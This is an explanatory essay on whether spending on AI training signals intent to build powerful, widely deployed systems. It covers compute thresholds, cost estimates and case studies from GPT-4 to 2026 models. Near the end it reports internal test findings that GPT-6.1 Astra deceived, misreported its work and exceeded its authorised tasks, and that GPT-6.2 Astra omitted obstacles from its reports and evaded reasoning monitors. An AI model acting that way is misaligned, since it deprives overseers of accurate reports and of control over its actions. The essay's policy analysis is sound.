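# Spending on AI training as evidence of intent to build powerful, widely deployed systems

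## Why large spending suggests a developer expects a significant system

In AI governance, the amount a developer spends on training a model serves as an early indicator of how powerful the developer expects the model to be. During training, computers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The developer commits the money before anyone can test what the model can do, so a good estimate of the cost is available earlier than any test results.

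Lawmakers have mostly relied on a measure closely tied to spending, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting duty at 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some legislators have also set a dollar figure, such as the $100 million in California's bill SB 1047. These rules impose duties on whoever exceeds a threshold, using compute or spending as a proxy for something nobody can yet measure directly.

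### The inference, and who holds which part of it

A developer is unlikely to commit a very large sum to training one model unless it expects the model to be highly capable. It must also expect to earn the money back, which for most businesses requires a great many users. If the plan works, the result will be a powerful and widely used system, so a government has reason to take an interest before release. This argument is a reconstruction. Different authors argue for different parts of it, mostly about compute rather than dollars, and none should be credited with all of it.

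The least controversial part of the argument is that the spending is deliberate. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that AI companies plan their training runs carefully, because a state-of-the-art run uses so many chips and so much money that a company has good reason to work out the compute in advance.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the amortised cost of the largest training runs (a share of the hardware's purchase price, plus energy) was growing 2.4-fold a year and, at that rate, would pass $1 billion by 2027. It predicted that investment on that scale would probably bring rapid advances, given how well scaling up had worked before. This prediction is about models, but it also suggests what developers expect, because they produced that track record and can safely be assumed to know it.

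The inference from large spending to wide use has the least support in this literature. Heim and Koessler treat a model's capabilities as a proxy for how widely people will use it and how heavily they will rely on it, but they don't argue from spending. The argument from spending rests on ordinary business reasoning about fixed costs. If a developer cleared a hypothetical $5 a month on each subscriber after paying for the computing that serves them, it would need about 2.7 million subscriber-years to recover $160 million, and about 17 million to recover $1 billion.

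Spending on training is evidence of what a developer expected when it committed the money. A firm that saw no way to earn back $160 million would probably not have spent it. Once spent, the money gives the developer no reason to release the model. A sensible firm releases a model if it expects future revenue to exceed the future cost of running it, whatever the training cost. The return also need not come from the general public. A developer might plan to sell to a few governments or drug companies, or to keep the model for its own research. Spending is therefore better evidence that the developer expects a lot of value than that it expects a lot of users.

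Some developers will spend heavily on a project they privately think is more likely to fail than succeed, because success would be worth so much to them. In the simplest model, a developer spends a sum C when p × V is at least C, where p is the chance that the project succeeds and V is what success would be worth to the developer. Spending $160 million is consistent with seeing either an 80% chance of a $200 million payoff or a 10% chance of a $1.6 billion payoff. An outsider can therefore infer a lower limit on p × V, but not the value of p or V separately. So "expects a significant system" has to mean "thinks the chance of one is worth this much".

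Writers on thresholds agree most on the case for early scrutiny. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that tying scrutiny to capabilities and risks themselves would be more direct, but notes that people often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after release. Compute can be estimated sooner. Heim and Koessler add that an estimate made before training lets a developer take precautions during it, such as guarding the model against theft.

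### Scaling laws

The confidence behind such purchases comes largely from scaling laws, which are experimentally observed relationships between a model's error and the compute, data and parameters used to build it. Error is usually measured as loss, a number for how badly the model predicts data. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling laws in 2020. They found that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%.

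Companies find even this seemingly poor return attractive because it kept recurring over many orders of magnitude. A developer can train a series of small models, fit a line to their losses, and roughly predict the loss of a much larger run. It can also estimate the compute beforehand, using a rule of thumb of six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training a model with one trillion parameters on about 16.7 trillion tokens, for example, takes about 10^26 FLOP.

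Loss is only an indirect measure of capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, notes that loss changes fairly smoothly with compute, while the ability to do real tasks changes much less evenly. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped well above chance at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a nearly correct answer as wrong. The article responds that all-or-nothing is often the measure people care about. Heim and Koessler also mention tasks on which larger models did worse, though on some of these, even larger models recovered.

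Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that none of these correlations is perfect. The imperfections compound. If, hypothetically, each correlation were 0.8 and compute were connected to risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 cubed, or about 0.51.

For the argument from spending, however, what the developer believes matters more than whether the belief is true. The scaling hypothesis is the view that scaling laws will continue to hold and to yield more capable systems. If it fails next year, a developer that has just spent $1 billion will have a disappointing model, but the spending will still have been evidence that the developer had high expectations. Scaling laws explain why developers expect returns from scale, and they also give outsiders some reason to think the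 developers are right.

### What 10^26 operations cost

The compute bill for a training run follows from a short formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is the peak number of operations per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the share of that peak speed the chips actually reach. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another.

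Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilisation, it performs about 3.46×10^14 FLOP per second, or 1.25×10^18 per hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take about 80 million chip-hours and cost about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Heim and Koessler put the same 10^26 operations at $70 million, less than half as much. They very probably assumed training with 8-bit numbers, which explains most of the gap. Their footnote gives a price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, which they call rather optimistic, but no precision or utilisation. At that price, $70 million buys about 39 million chip-hours, so each chip would have to deliver 7.1×10^14 operations per second. That is 72% of the chip's peak for 16-bit numbers, which is implausibly high, but only 36% of its peak for 8-bit numbers, which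 it handles twice as fast.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, made a similar calculation in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, and it supports the same conclusion. Assuming 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, he estimated a cost of $69.4 million. He noted that some leading developers had trained with 8-bit numbers, and that Google claimed a utilisation of about 46% for its PaLM model. He also did the calculation for the A100, the previous generation of chip.

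| Estimate for 10^26 FLOP | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 9.89×10^14 | 35% | $2.00 | 80 million | $160 million |
| Clark, H100, 8-bit | 2.0×10^15 | 40% | $2.00 | 35 million | $69 million |
| Clark, A100, 16-bit | 3.12×10^14 | 60% | $0.80 | 148 million | $119 million |
| Heim and Koessler, H100 | not given | not given | $1.80 | 39 million (implied) | $70 million |

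All four figures cover rented compute for one successful run. Clark multiplied his by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures, which raised the 8-bit estimate to $104 million. None includes staff costs or the experiments that precede the final training run, which produces the released model. These experiments can cost more than the final run. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2024 that final runs cost tens of millions of dollars and that the full cost, including earlier runs and experiments, was around $100 million.

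The formula also shows why the relationship between dollars and FLOP changes over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. A run that costs $160 million today would therefore cost about $80 million two years later, and crossing a fixed FLOP threshold would represent a smaller financial commitment each year. Better algorithms reduce the cost of a given capability further. According to estimates in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, they are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months. If both trends held, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP and $160 million would take 10^25 FLOP and about $7 million after two and a half years. High spending therefore helps identify developers at the frontier, but it is a much weaker indicator of who can reach last year's frontier.

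### Costly signals and revealed preference

Economists and political scientists have a theory of when an expensive action is good evidence of what someone believes or intends. Michael Spence set out the original version in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in his model cannot observe which applicants are productive. A productive worker is worth a wage of 2 and an unproductive one a wage of 1, and a level of education y costs the productive worker y/2 and the unproductive worker y. Suppose employers pay 2 only to people with at least y\* of education, where y\* is between 1 and 2. The productive worker then studies, because 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1, and the unproductive worker does not, because 2 − y\* is less than 1. Employers can tell the groups apart even if the education teaches nothing, but only because it costs the unproductive worker more.

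James Fearon applied the idea to international crises in 1997. A government that wants to show resolve can tie its hands, for instance by making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning. Or it can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, an expense it bears whether or not it fights. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied this theory to AI. It added two mechanisms to Fearon's, costs that fall due over time and costs that a sender pays up front but can later earn back. The paper examines how governments and companies can make their intentions on AI credible, for example by investing in facilities for testing systems.

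Spending on training resembles a sunk cost, since the developer cannot recover the chip rental if the model disappoints. But Spence's graduate and Fearon's general act in order to be seen, whereas developers do not buy compute to inform regulators. Their spending is closer to what economists call revealed preference, in which people's choices about what to pay for are used to infer what they want and believe. In one respect that makes it better evidence than a message, because no developer inflates a bill to persuade a regulator that its model is dangerous. However, a company that needs capital may find that a very large budget attracts investors, in which case the figure is partly advertising.

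Spence's condition about unequal cost also applies here. An outsider can learn a good deal about a start-up that has raised $200 million if it spends $160 million on training, but rather little about a company with tens of billions in yearly profit, which can afford that sum as insurance against falling behind. Companies also have more mundane motives. Hooker (2024) notes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that buying more compute fits quarterly planning, and that proposing a bigger model is less risky for a team than proposing a new method. On this account, part of the spending reflects institutional caution. Scaling is the cautious choice only because people expect it to work, so the spending is still evidence of their expectations, but they may expect only steady improvement.

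Once a law sets a threshold based on spending, developers have a reason to keep the figure low. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, describe several ways to do this. A developer can leave out the cost of a more powerful "teacher" model whose outputs it used for training, as they believe DeepSeek did in its much-quoted figure of under $6 million. It can publish a half-finished model openly and then count it as a free resource. It can also reduce either cost or compute by increasing the other, because text from human writers is expensive but needs no compute, while machine-generated text is cheap but needs a lot. They recommend counting the whole project, requiring itemised accounts that an auditor can check, and setting separate thresholds for cost and compute so that a developer who evades one still meets the other.

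Proving legal intent requires more than showing that a developer expected a capable system. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a court might weigh training compute when deciding whether a harm was foreseeable, because scaling laws make the link between compute and performance widely known. A developer that paid for large-scale training would find it harder to claim that the model's capabilities were a surprise. It could still truthfully say that it never meant the model to do harm, and its financial records would not show otherwise.

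### How accurate a flag has to be

A flag is an observable fact that justifies a closer look without proving danger. Whether spending is accurate enough to serve as a flag depends on what a government does after flagging a project. Suppose developers start 1,000 training projects, and 10 of them lead to powerful and widely used systems. Regulators flag every project above a certain cost, which catches 9 of the 10 along with 20 projects that do not lead to such systems.

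| | Becomes powerful and widely used | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 970 | 971 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 29 flagged projects, 9 matter, or 31%, compared with 1% of all projects and about 0.1% of those without a flag. The flag is therefore very informative, even though more than two-thirds of the projects it picks out are false positives. This is normal when important projects are rare. The flag wrongly flags only 2% of the unimportant projects, but there are 990 of them, so it produces 20 false positives.

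The cost of false positives depends on what the flag requires developers to do. If they must notify the government, at $50,000 each, the 20 false positives waste $1 million, a trivial price for knowing about nine of the ten projects that matter. If the flag triggers a ban, and each abandoned project would have been worth $100 million, the same 20 errors waste $2 billion. A ban also stops the nine correctly flagged projects, which are powerful and widely used but not necessarily dangerous. If one of the nine would have caused serious harm, the government has stopped 28 other projects to prevent it.

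Testing falls between the two. It costs money, but it also makes it more likely that a project still flagged afterward is important. Suppose the government has all 29 flagged projects tested, and the tests classify nine in ten of them correctly. About 8 important projects and 2 others would remain flagged, raising the share of important projects from 31% to 80%. A crude flag is therefore tolerable as a first stage, because a later stage can remove projects that were flagged by mistake.

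### Hooker's objection, and the replies

Hooker's essay makes the fullest case against using scale to identify risky models. She argues that compute thresholds, as they now stand, are shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Her most striking evidence is that some small models outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of openly available language models, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. She attributes gains like these to better data, better training techniques, and methods that use compute when the model answers instead of when it trains. She cites estimates that methods of this last kind can yield 5 to 20 times the base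 level of performance, but a count of training FLOP doesn't include the compute they use.

She also objects that two models with identical training compute get the same rating even if only one developer trained its model to refuse harmful requests. She writes that none of the policies justifies choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. She adds that several biology models had already passed or come near the executive order's special limit of 10^23 FLOP without seeming riskier than their predecessors.

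The comparison of Llama with Falcon is a little weaker than it looks, because it uses parameter counts, while the laws set their thresholds in operations. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the six-operations rule, that makes roughly 7×10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8×10^24 for Falcon. Llama, the better model, still used less compute, but the gap is about fivefold, compared with twenty-two-fold for parameters. Both models fall below 10^25 FLOP, so neither would have met either law's threshold. Her evidence shows that compute is a poor way to rank models in the middle of the range and across different years. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that, at a given date, the most expensive runs include most of the most capable models.

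Her point about compute outside training has held up better. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) makes the related argument that developers can trade training compute against inference compute (what the model uses when it runs), so any measure of performance should include both. It also notes that developers can pass a large model's abilities to a smaller one, which keeps much of the performance without the large training run. In the invented example, changes like these would move important projects from the flagged row to the unflagged one. If regulators flagged only 5 of the 10 important projects along with the same 20 others, the share of flagged projects that matter would drop from 31% to 20%, and half of the important projects would go unflagged.

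Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism and call training compute a very crude proxy for risk. But they reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds. In their view, a threshold should be an initial filter that selects models for scrutiny, and tests and risk assessments should then determine which safety measures the developer must take. A crude measure should trigger light, provisional duties, while burdensome or final ones should wait for a more precise measure. The US Environmental Protection Agency already takes this approach in ecological risk assessments. It first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and does a thorough study only if it does. The EU's AI Act similarly lets a developer whose model crosses the threshold argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

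*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that governments need some threshold to decide which models to test, and that spending on a model tracks its performance even less well than compute does. The claim about spending is plausible, because prices, discounts and salaries all add noise. But spending has an advantage over compute as a sign of what a developer expects, because managers approve budgets in dollars and the total includes things, such as expert-written data, that a FLOP count leaves out.

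In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answer Hooker by considering what a rule requires of developers. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They grant that a poor proxy is a serious problem for substantive rules, and that governments would need careful cost-benefit analysis before imposing them. They see little harm in using one for a process rule such as registration, because the government would learn about frontier development and the companies covered unintentionally would only have to fill in forms. They respond to the worry that registration will lead to heavier rules by pointing out that the new information would first have to persuade policymakers that such rules were needed.

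They are right about the burden on developers, but government staff also have to read the forms. Hooker stresses that governments are short of technical staff, and every false positive takes up some of their time. For now, the workload is probably manageable if the threshold is high. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimated that only a few companies were capable of frontier runs in 2025, each making one or two a year. If the threshold stays fixed, the workload grows as falling prices bring more developers above it.

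Low-burden registration also does not address false negatives, the dangerous projects that cost too little to attract attention. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When researchers reversed its goal to favor toxicity instead of avoiding it, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. These included known chemical weapons agents and novel compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models pose significant risks, and leave them partly to other kinds of regulation. A spending threshold low enough to catch such tools would also cover a large part of ordinary scientific computing.

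## The costliest models since GPT-4 and how widely they were released

If heavy spending identifies powerful and widely used systems, the models developers have already spent heavily on should be both. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, clearly was. Since then, several big models have fallen short of their developers' expectations or been withheld from the public, and nobody outside the companies knows what the newest ones cost.

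### What the largest runs cost

Much of the public data on training costs over time comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. The paper selects 41 models from a database of 796 notable ones. Each was among the ten most compute-intensive models when it was released, between October 2015 and the end of 2023. The paper calculates the cost of each final training run as the hardware's depreciation during the run plus the cost of electricity.

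Hardware loses value because newer chips offer more computing per dollar. The researchers set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip worth 10^−0.14, or about 72%, of its price after twelve months. The hardware cost of a run is then roughly:

cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the initial annual depreciation rate, calculated as 0.14 × ln 10. A hypothetical cluster of 20,000 chips at $20,000 each would cost $400 million to buy, but a 90-day run on it would cost about $32 million before electricity.

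This is why GPT-4 can have several very different price tags, all of them defensible.

| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Value the hardware lost during the final run, plus energy | $40 million |
| Renting the same computing from a cloud company | about $80 million |
| Value the hardware lost over the whole development | $90 million |
| Whole development: hardware, energy and staff | about $140–190 million |
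| Buying the hardware outright | $800 million |

Two of these figures are derived. The rental figure roughly doubles the estimate from the researchers' own method, because cloud prices gave costs about twice as high on average. The whole-development figure is based on a closer study of four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), in which hardware made up 47–64% of the total, staff 29–49% (including equity) and energy 2–6%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which fits the whole-development figure.

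$40 million is probably too low a figure for judging what OpenAI expected of GPT-4, since it leaves out the cost of experiments and staff. But $800 million, the cost of the whole cluster, is too high, because the chips could later train and run other models.

The 2.4-fold yearly growth rate is more certain than any single cost estimate. Its 90% range runs from 2.0 to 2.9, and estimates based on cloud prices gave almost the same rate, but it still depends on which models are in the sample. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), fitted a line to 25 large systems and found growth of only about 1.6-fold a year, which implied a cost of $80 million for a large run at the start of 2030. The study treated that line as unreliable for forecasting and based its best guess on a starting cost of $380 million for the largest run in 2025, with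 a range from $55 million to $1.5 billion.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) put the cost of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at around $500 million and expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less. The article also uses $200 million for GPT-4.5 in a worked example, so that model's cost is best given as a range of $200 million to $500 million. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million would give roughly similar figures, about $220 million by the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and $310 million by that of Grok 4 in July, though the estimates may not cover the same items. All of these figures are lower than Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in April 2024, when he said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year.

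### GPT-4, where everything went together

There is direct evidence of what OpenAI expected from GPT-4. In its technical report of March 2023, OpenAI describes using scaling laws to predict the model's final loss accurately. It also predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI therefore had good reason to think that the model would be a large improvement, though these predictions did not cover customer demand.

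GPT-4 was much more capable than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. Later researchers thought the comparison with human test takers was too generous, but few people disputed that GPT-4 was a large improvement.

GPT-4 quickly came into wide use. OpenAI sold access to it through a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription and to outside developers, and Microsoft put it into the Bing search engine. By November 2023 OpenAI counted 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, but people on the free version mostly got the older GPT-3.5. Fewer people therefore used GPT-4 itself, and OpenAI did not publish that number.

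A regulator who knew GPT-4's training budget in 2022 and inferred that the system would be powerful and widely used would have been right. This is somewhat weak support for the inference, because GPT-4 is also the case that made it seem plausible to so many people. The inference needs to be tested on later models.

### Why GPT-4.5 lost out to a cheaper successor

GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI had to spread the training over several clusters because no single one had enough compute, according to remarks by its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, collected in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. Epoch AI thinks the project was likely an attempt at the model OpenAI would have called GPT-5.

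*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, finds that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 about as much as scaling laws predict, or slightly more. The post draws a line relating compute to benchmark scores for eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and extends it to GPT-4.5. Meta released the Llama models within eight months of 2024, so differences between them should mostly reflect scale and not better techniques. Using one company's models to predict another's is rough, but the result is evidence against the view that GPT-4.5's training run simply failed.

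OpenAI's spending on GPT-4.5 bought about the improvement expected, but few customers wanted the model at its price. Lockwood lists it at $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million of output, 15 and 10 times the prices he gives for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. He thinks the prices probably reflect the model's size. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 only as a preview and withdrew it from its developer service in July 2025, less than five months after launch. Competitors had also caught up by other means. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster. He is an outsider, but the quick withdrawal is consistent with his account.

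GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Epoch AI judges that its final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, whereas each previous whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. The reason was a change in post-training, the shorter stage in which developers refine a model after pre-training. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

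At Epoch AI's illustrative prices, a developer might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Tripling the pre-training budget would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training budget would cost another $4 million and help at least as much. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer match the old performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, which cuts the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is a rough figure based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

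OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5 and got something better than either model, but Epoch AI thinks it didn't have time. Reasoning training requires many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training problems, which people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, and customers had been expecting a "GPT-5" since late 2023. A smaller model could be released sooner. It was also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered to OpenAI, because OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

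GPT-5, the cheaper of the two models, was released to far more people. OpenAI made it the default for all ChatGPT users, including free ones, when by the company's count there were about 700 million of them a week. Ranking the two models by the cost of the final training run would put the less capable and less used one first.

Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projections, that the company's spending on R&D compute, which covers all experiments and training, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, although its final training run took less. OpenAI had shifted its spending toward other R&D without lowering its expectations.

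A fixed threshold also works better than a ranking in this case. Common estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2×10^25 operations. If GPT-5 used at least as much, both it and GPT-4.5 were above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and a regulator would have looked at both. A threshold set between the two, at a level that seemed sensible in early 2025, would have missed GPT-5.

Epoch AI did not expect the savings to last. It cites one estimate that reasoning training grows tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of the cost of pre-training, it would reach 10% after four months and 100% after eight, at which point tripling it again would be expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it credited "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" in its announcement,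 *GPT-6 Astra*. That suggests a return to scale, though the announcement is marketing copy and gives no figures for compute or cost.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still in training, and claimed that it already beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. The next month, the press reported that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify it. Meta does not appear to have released the model publicly since.

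Meta did not publish Behemoth's cost. According to Epoch AI, the model used more than three times GPT-4's training compute, yet did not clearly outperform the best models of competing companies. Three times GPT-4's 2×10^25 operations is 6×10^25, which would cost almost $100 million at the rental price worked out earlier for 16-bit training, $160 million per 10^26 operations. The true cost could easily be higher or lower, since it depends on Meta's hardware costs and on how efficiently the chips ran.

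Behemoth is the clearest known case of a developer paying for what it expected to be a leading model and not getting one. Its performance was respectable by the standards of two years earlier, but other developers had since reached the same level with fewer resources. The most expensive models and the best models now only partly overlapped. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, which compounds to about 56-fold over the same period.

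Meta used Behemoth as a teacher model for the smaller Llama 4 Maverick, which it released for anyone to download. An expensive model can therefore reach the public indirectly even if nobody outside the company uses it. A regulator who looked only at released models would see Maverick's own training run but miss Behemoth's larger one.

### Two powerful models that their developers held back in 2026

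GPT-4.5 and Behemoth cast doubt on the assumption that heavy spending produces a leading model. In 2026, the weak assumption was instead that a powerful model would be widely available.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. It gave access to selected companies and organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software, and said it restricted access because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting such flaws. Anthropic plainly believed the model was powerful, since it turned away paying customers. The small number of users understates the model's importance, because some of them maintain software that much of the world depends on. By the autumn Anthropic was selling another line of powerful models, called Fable.

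OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but did not release it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company expected to build the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, so there is little doubt that it intended wide use. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. Both articles draw on a Wall Street Journal report, and OpenAI's customers never got to test the claimed improvement.

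OpenAI shelved the model's release in late September because of its behaviour in internal tests. The model was deceptive more often than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. Such behaviour matters more when a model is better at working alone.

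By then OpenAI had already paid for the training, but it shelved the model anyway. The budget correctly suggested that OpenAI expected a strong model and meant to sell it. It was not a reliable guide to what OpenAI would do with the model afterward.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much GPT-6.1 Astra cost beyond what the company had already spent on GPT-6 Astra. The name suggests an update, and developers often make updates by giving an existing model more post-training. If OpenAI did that here, the extra cost may have been modest, and the case is better evidence about the link between capability and release than about large budgets.

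The delay lasted less than two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after a pause in training its most capable systems. The company resumed that training only after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as its model for the hardest projects and Sol as a cheaper model for everyday work. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*, Astra went to outside developers and to paying ChatGPT customers, including companies and universities. In OpenAI's own tests, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks with many steps, at less than a third of the cost per task.

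OpenAI had not clearly solved the problem before it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety report for the model, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It was the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's own "High" threshold for capabilities that could speed up AI research. OpenAI's release standards evidently allowed for some of this, and no one could have inferred those standards from the training budget.

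### Costs that nobody outside the company knows

The table compares these models. "Unknown" means no public estimate of the model's training cost appears in the sources discussed here.

| Model | Cost estimate and its source | Capability evidence | Release and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $40 million for the final run, $800 million to buy the hardware (*The rising costs of training frontier AI models*) | Large gains over GPT-3.5 on exams, in OpenAI's tests | ChatGPT subscribers, developers and Bing; very wide use |
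| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Between $200 million and $500 million (Epoch AI) | About as good as its compute predicted (tmychow); GPT-5 beat it at coding and search (Epoch AI) | Preview only; OpenAI withdrew it from developers within five months |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Unknown; probably less compute than GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI) | State of the art at release (Epoch AI) | Default for all ChatGPT users |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | Unknown; more than three times GPT-4's compute (Epoch AI) | No clear lead over rivals (Epoch AI) | No known public release; served as a teacher for Maverick |
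| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Unknown | Skill at finding software flaws, according to Anthropic | Selected organisations only |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Unknown | Expected to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra (Gangwar) | Shelved before launch |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | Unknown | 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work (ASCII.jp) | Paying ChatGPT customers and developers |

Cost figures become scarcer as the models become more powerful. Spending is attractive as a proxy mainly because it is available before test results, but only the developer has it that early. Everyone else now gets the test results first. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's score of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems on the day of its launch, and outsiders still don't know what the model cost.

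Company accounts do not show how much a model's final training run cost. Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the 2026 sum went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. But Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers, so a single final run could have taken $300 million of that $5.93 billion or $3 billion.

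Outsiders can try to infer a model's size from its price, as Lockwood did from GPT-4.5's high price, but the method is unreliable. According to ASCII.jp, OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. That is 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, and about a ninth of GPT-4.5's input price and a quarter of its output price. These lower prices don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra cost less to train, because better chips, more efficient software and competition all push prices down.

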